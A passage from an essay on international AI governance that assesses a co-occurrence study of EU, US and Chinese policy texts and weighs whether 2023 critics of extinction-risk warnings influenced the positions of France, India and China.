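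They had software move through each set of texts 15 terms at a time and record which terms appeared together in each window. Some pairs will meet by chance, so they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

Here P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "safety" is in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" is in 50. By chance, they would appear together in 5 windows. If they appear together in 20, that is four times as often as expected by chance, and the formula gives about 0.35. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together.

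| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term linked to the most others | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Closest terms to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They think governments fail to coordinate because they are regulating different things under the name "AI", not only because they are rivals.

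The European result looks solid, since "health" appears dozens of times. The American result is weaker, because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the texts Guo and Zhang counted, which is too little to show what a government means by safety. A term that occurs once falls inside 15 overlapping windows, and their figures put each of these terms in exactly 15. The Chinese link with stability appears to rest on about nine mentions. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

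The study's argument against rivalry goes too far. Two governments can regulate AI in different ways and still compete for the same chips, engineers and customers, and France's commission plainly thought governments were doing both. But the study gives good reason to interpret China's signature at Bletchley Park cautiously. The Chinese term *anquan* covers national security and public order as well as technical safety, so Chinese officials could endorse a declaration on AI safety without accepting Britain's idea of what needed protecting.

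### Positions the critics did not need to cause

The 2023 critique seems more likely to have influenced France than any other country, since LeCun helped write a report there that dismissed the end of humanity as a horror scenario. Even there, the critique gave the government an argument for an industrial policy that it had been pursuing since 2018. But Macron's government fought the duties on general-purpose models, which were what the critics outside industry wanted most.

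It is harder to tell whether the critics influenced India's promise to regulate user harm. Chandrasekhar may have heard their arguments at Bletchley Park, where some of them were guests, but he had already announced the policy in June and attributed it to his experience with social media. Minutes or correspondence showing that his ministry consulted AI ethics researchers that spring would strengthen the case for influence. China's known contacts were instead with scientists who had signed the warnings, and its demands for access would have made sense even without any talk of extinction.
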